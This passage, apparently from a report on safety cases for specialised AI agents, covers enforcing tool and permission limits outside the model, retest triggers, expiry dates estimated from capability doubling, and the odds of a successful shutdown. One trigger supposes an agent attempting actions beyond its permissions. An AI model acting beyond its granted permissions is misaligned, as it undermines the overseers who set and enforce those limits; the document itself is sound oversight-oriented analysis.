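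Tools and permissions make better boundaries than subject matter because a program can check whether an agent has a command line but can't reliably check whether a request counts as office work. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) distinguishes agents for a specific domain from general-purpose ones such as Claude Code, which can edit files, run commands and use the internet. The two kinds raise different safety concerns. By this standard, an office agent with a command line is close to a general-purpose agent, even if it was fine-tuned only on examples about invoices.

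These limits help only if software outside the model, such as a network filter, enforces them. An instruction not to open other websites depends on the agent obeying it.

### Expiry dates and retesting

A claim with limits can also become false over time. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case want a list of events that would reopen a case. They also want developers to collect reports of odd behaviour and near misses and use them to update the risk assessment. Feakins and colleagues also want safety cases kept up to date, and cite an earlier criticism of those that end up as "shelf-ware".

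For the office agent, any of these events should trigger a retest:

- The developer updates the underlying model, or anyone fine-tunes the agent.
- A customer adds a tool, a permission or permanent memory.
- A new scaffold or a larger token budget raises the same model's intrusion score by more than the safety margin allows.
- The agent tries to do something outside its permissions, even if a filter stops it.

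An expiry date protects against changes that nobody notices. A company that expects to move its agent to newer models can estimate one from the rate of progress:

time until the margin is gone = number of doublings left × time per doubling

Suppose the current model can complete hacking tasks that take an expert one hour, and the dangerous level is eight hours, which is three doublings away. At the AI Security Institute's February 2026 estimate of 4.7 months per doubling, the margin would last about 14 months, or 24 months at its earlier estimate of 8. The company should set a date well before the 14 months are up, because the newest models had already exceeded the February trend. Each new model still needs its own test, even if the date is far off.

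Triggers are useful only if somebody acts on them. Barrett and colleagues consider a hypothetical claim that a developer would take its AI system offline within seven days of a new type of cyberattack. The developer would have to detect the attack within one day, revise the safety case within the next five and shut the system down within one more. Barrett and colleagues put their confidence in these steps at 48%, 81% and 56%. All three have to succeed, so confidence in the whole response is only about 22%. An office agent's developer should rehearse a shutdown before relying on one.

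### Where weak transfer is most useful

Weak transfer is most useful after somebody has tested the underlying model thoroughly. In the example with 1,000 agents, suppose the company first runs the direct test on each agent's underlying model, with the same error rates as before. Among the agents whose underlying models fail the test, 855 cannot break in, about 5 could before office training, and about 48 learned to from office training. An agent in this group therefore has a 94.2% probability of being unable to break in.

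If the company now finds weak transfer, the probability rises to 98.1%, close to the 98.8% from testing the finished agent directly. Weak transfer removes about two-thirds of the remaining doubt, compared with about a third when it was the only evidence, because most of the remaining able agents learned from office training and the transfer study is good at finding those. The calculation assumes that the two tests share no weakness, so the company should not run both with the same poor scaffold.

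Weak transfer supports a modest argument about which agents to test first. A developer with 300 specialised agents built from one model can test that model thoroughly, measure transfer for each agent, and use the results to rank the agents for testing. An agent that improved at server administration should come before one that improved only at booking appointments. The developer should also fully test a few randomly chosen low-ranked agents to check whether the ranking misses dangerous ones. Untested agents could have tighter permissions in the meantime.

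The other good use of weak transfer as evidence is for small, specialised models with restricted access. A payroll agent with 3 billion parameters would probably start far below the dangerous level of ability, and it might have only four fixed functions and no internet connection. These restrictions would limit the harm if the claim about its ability were false.

Safety engineers accept less evidence for less critical systems. DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, grades software by how serious a failure would be and requires less evidence for the lower grades. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* notes that aviation-level reliability takes massively more rigour and evidence than everyday reliability. For the payroll agent, a short direct test and a transfer study might be enough. If the company later rebuilds the agent on a frontier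 model, neither result applies to the new version, even if the training data and the four functions stay the same.
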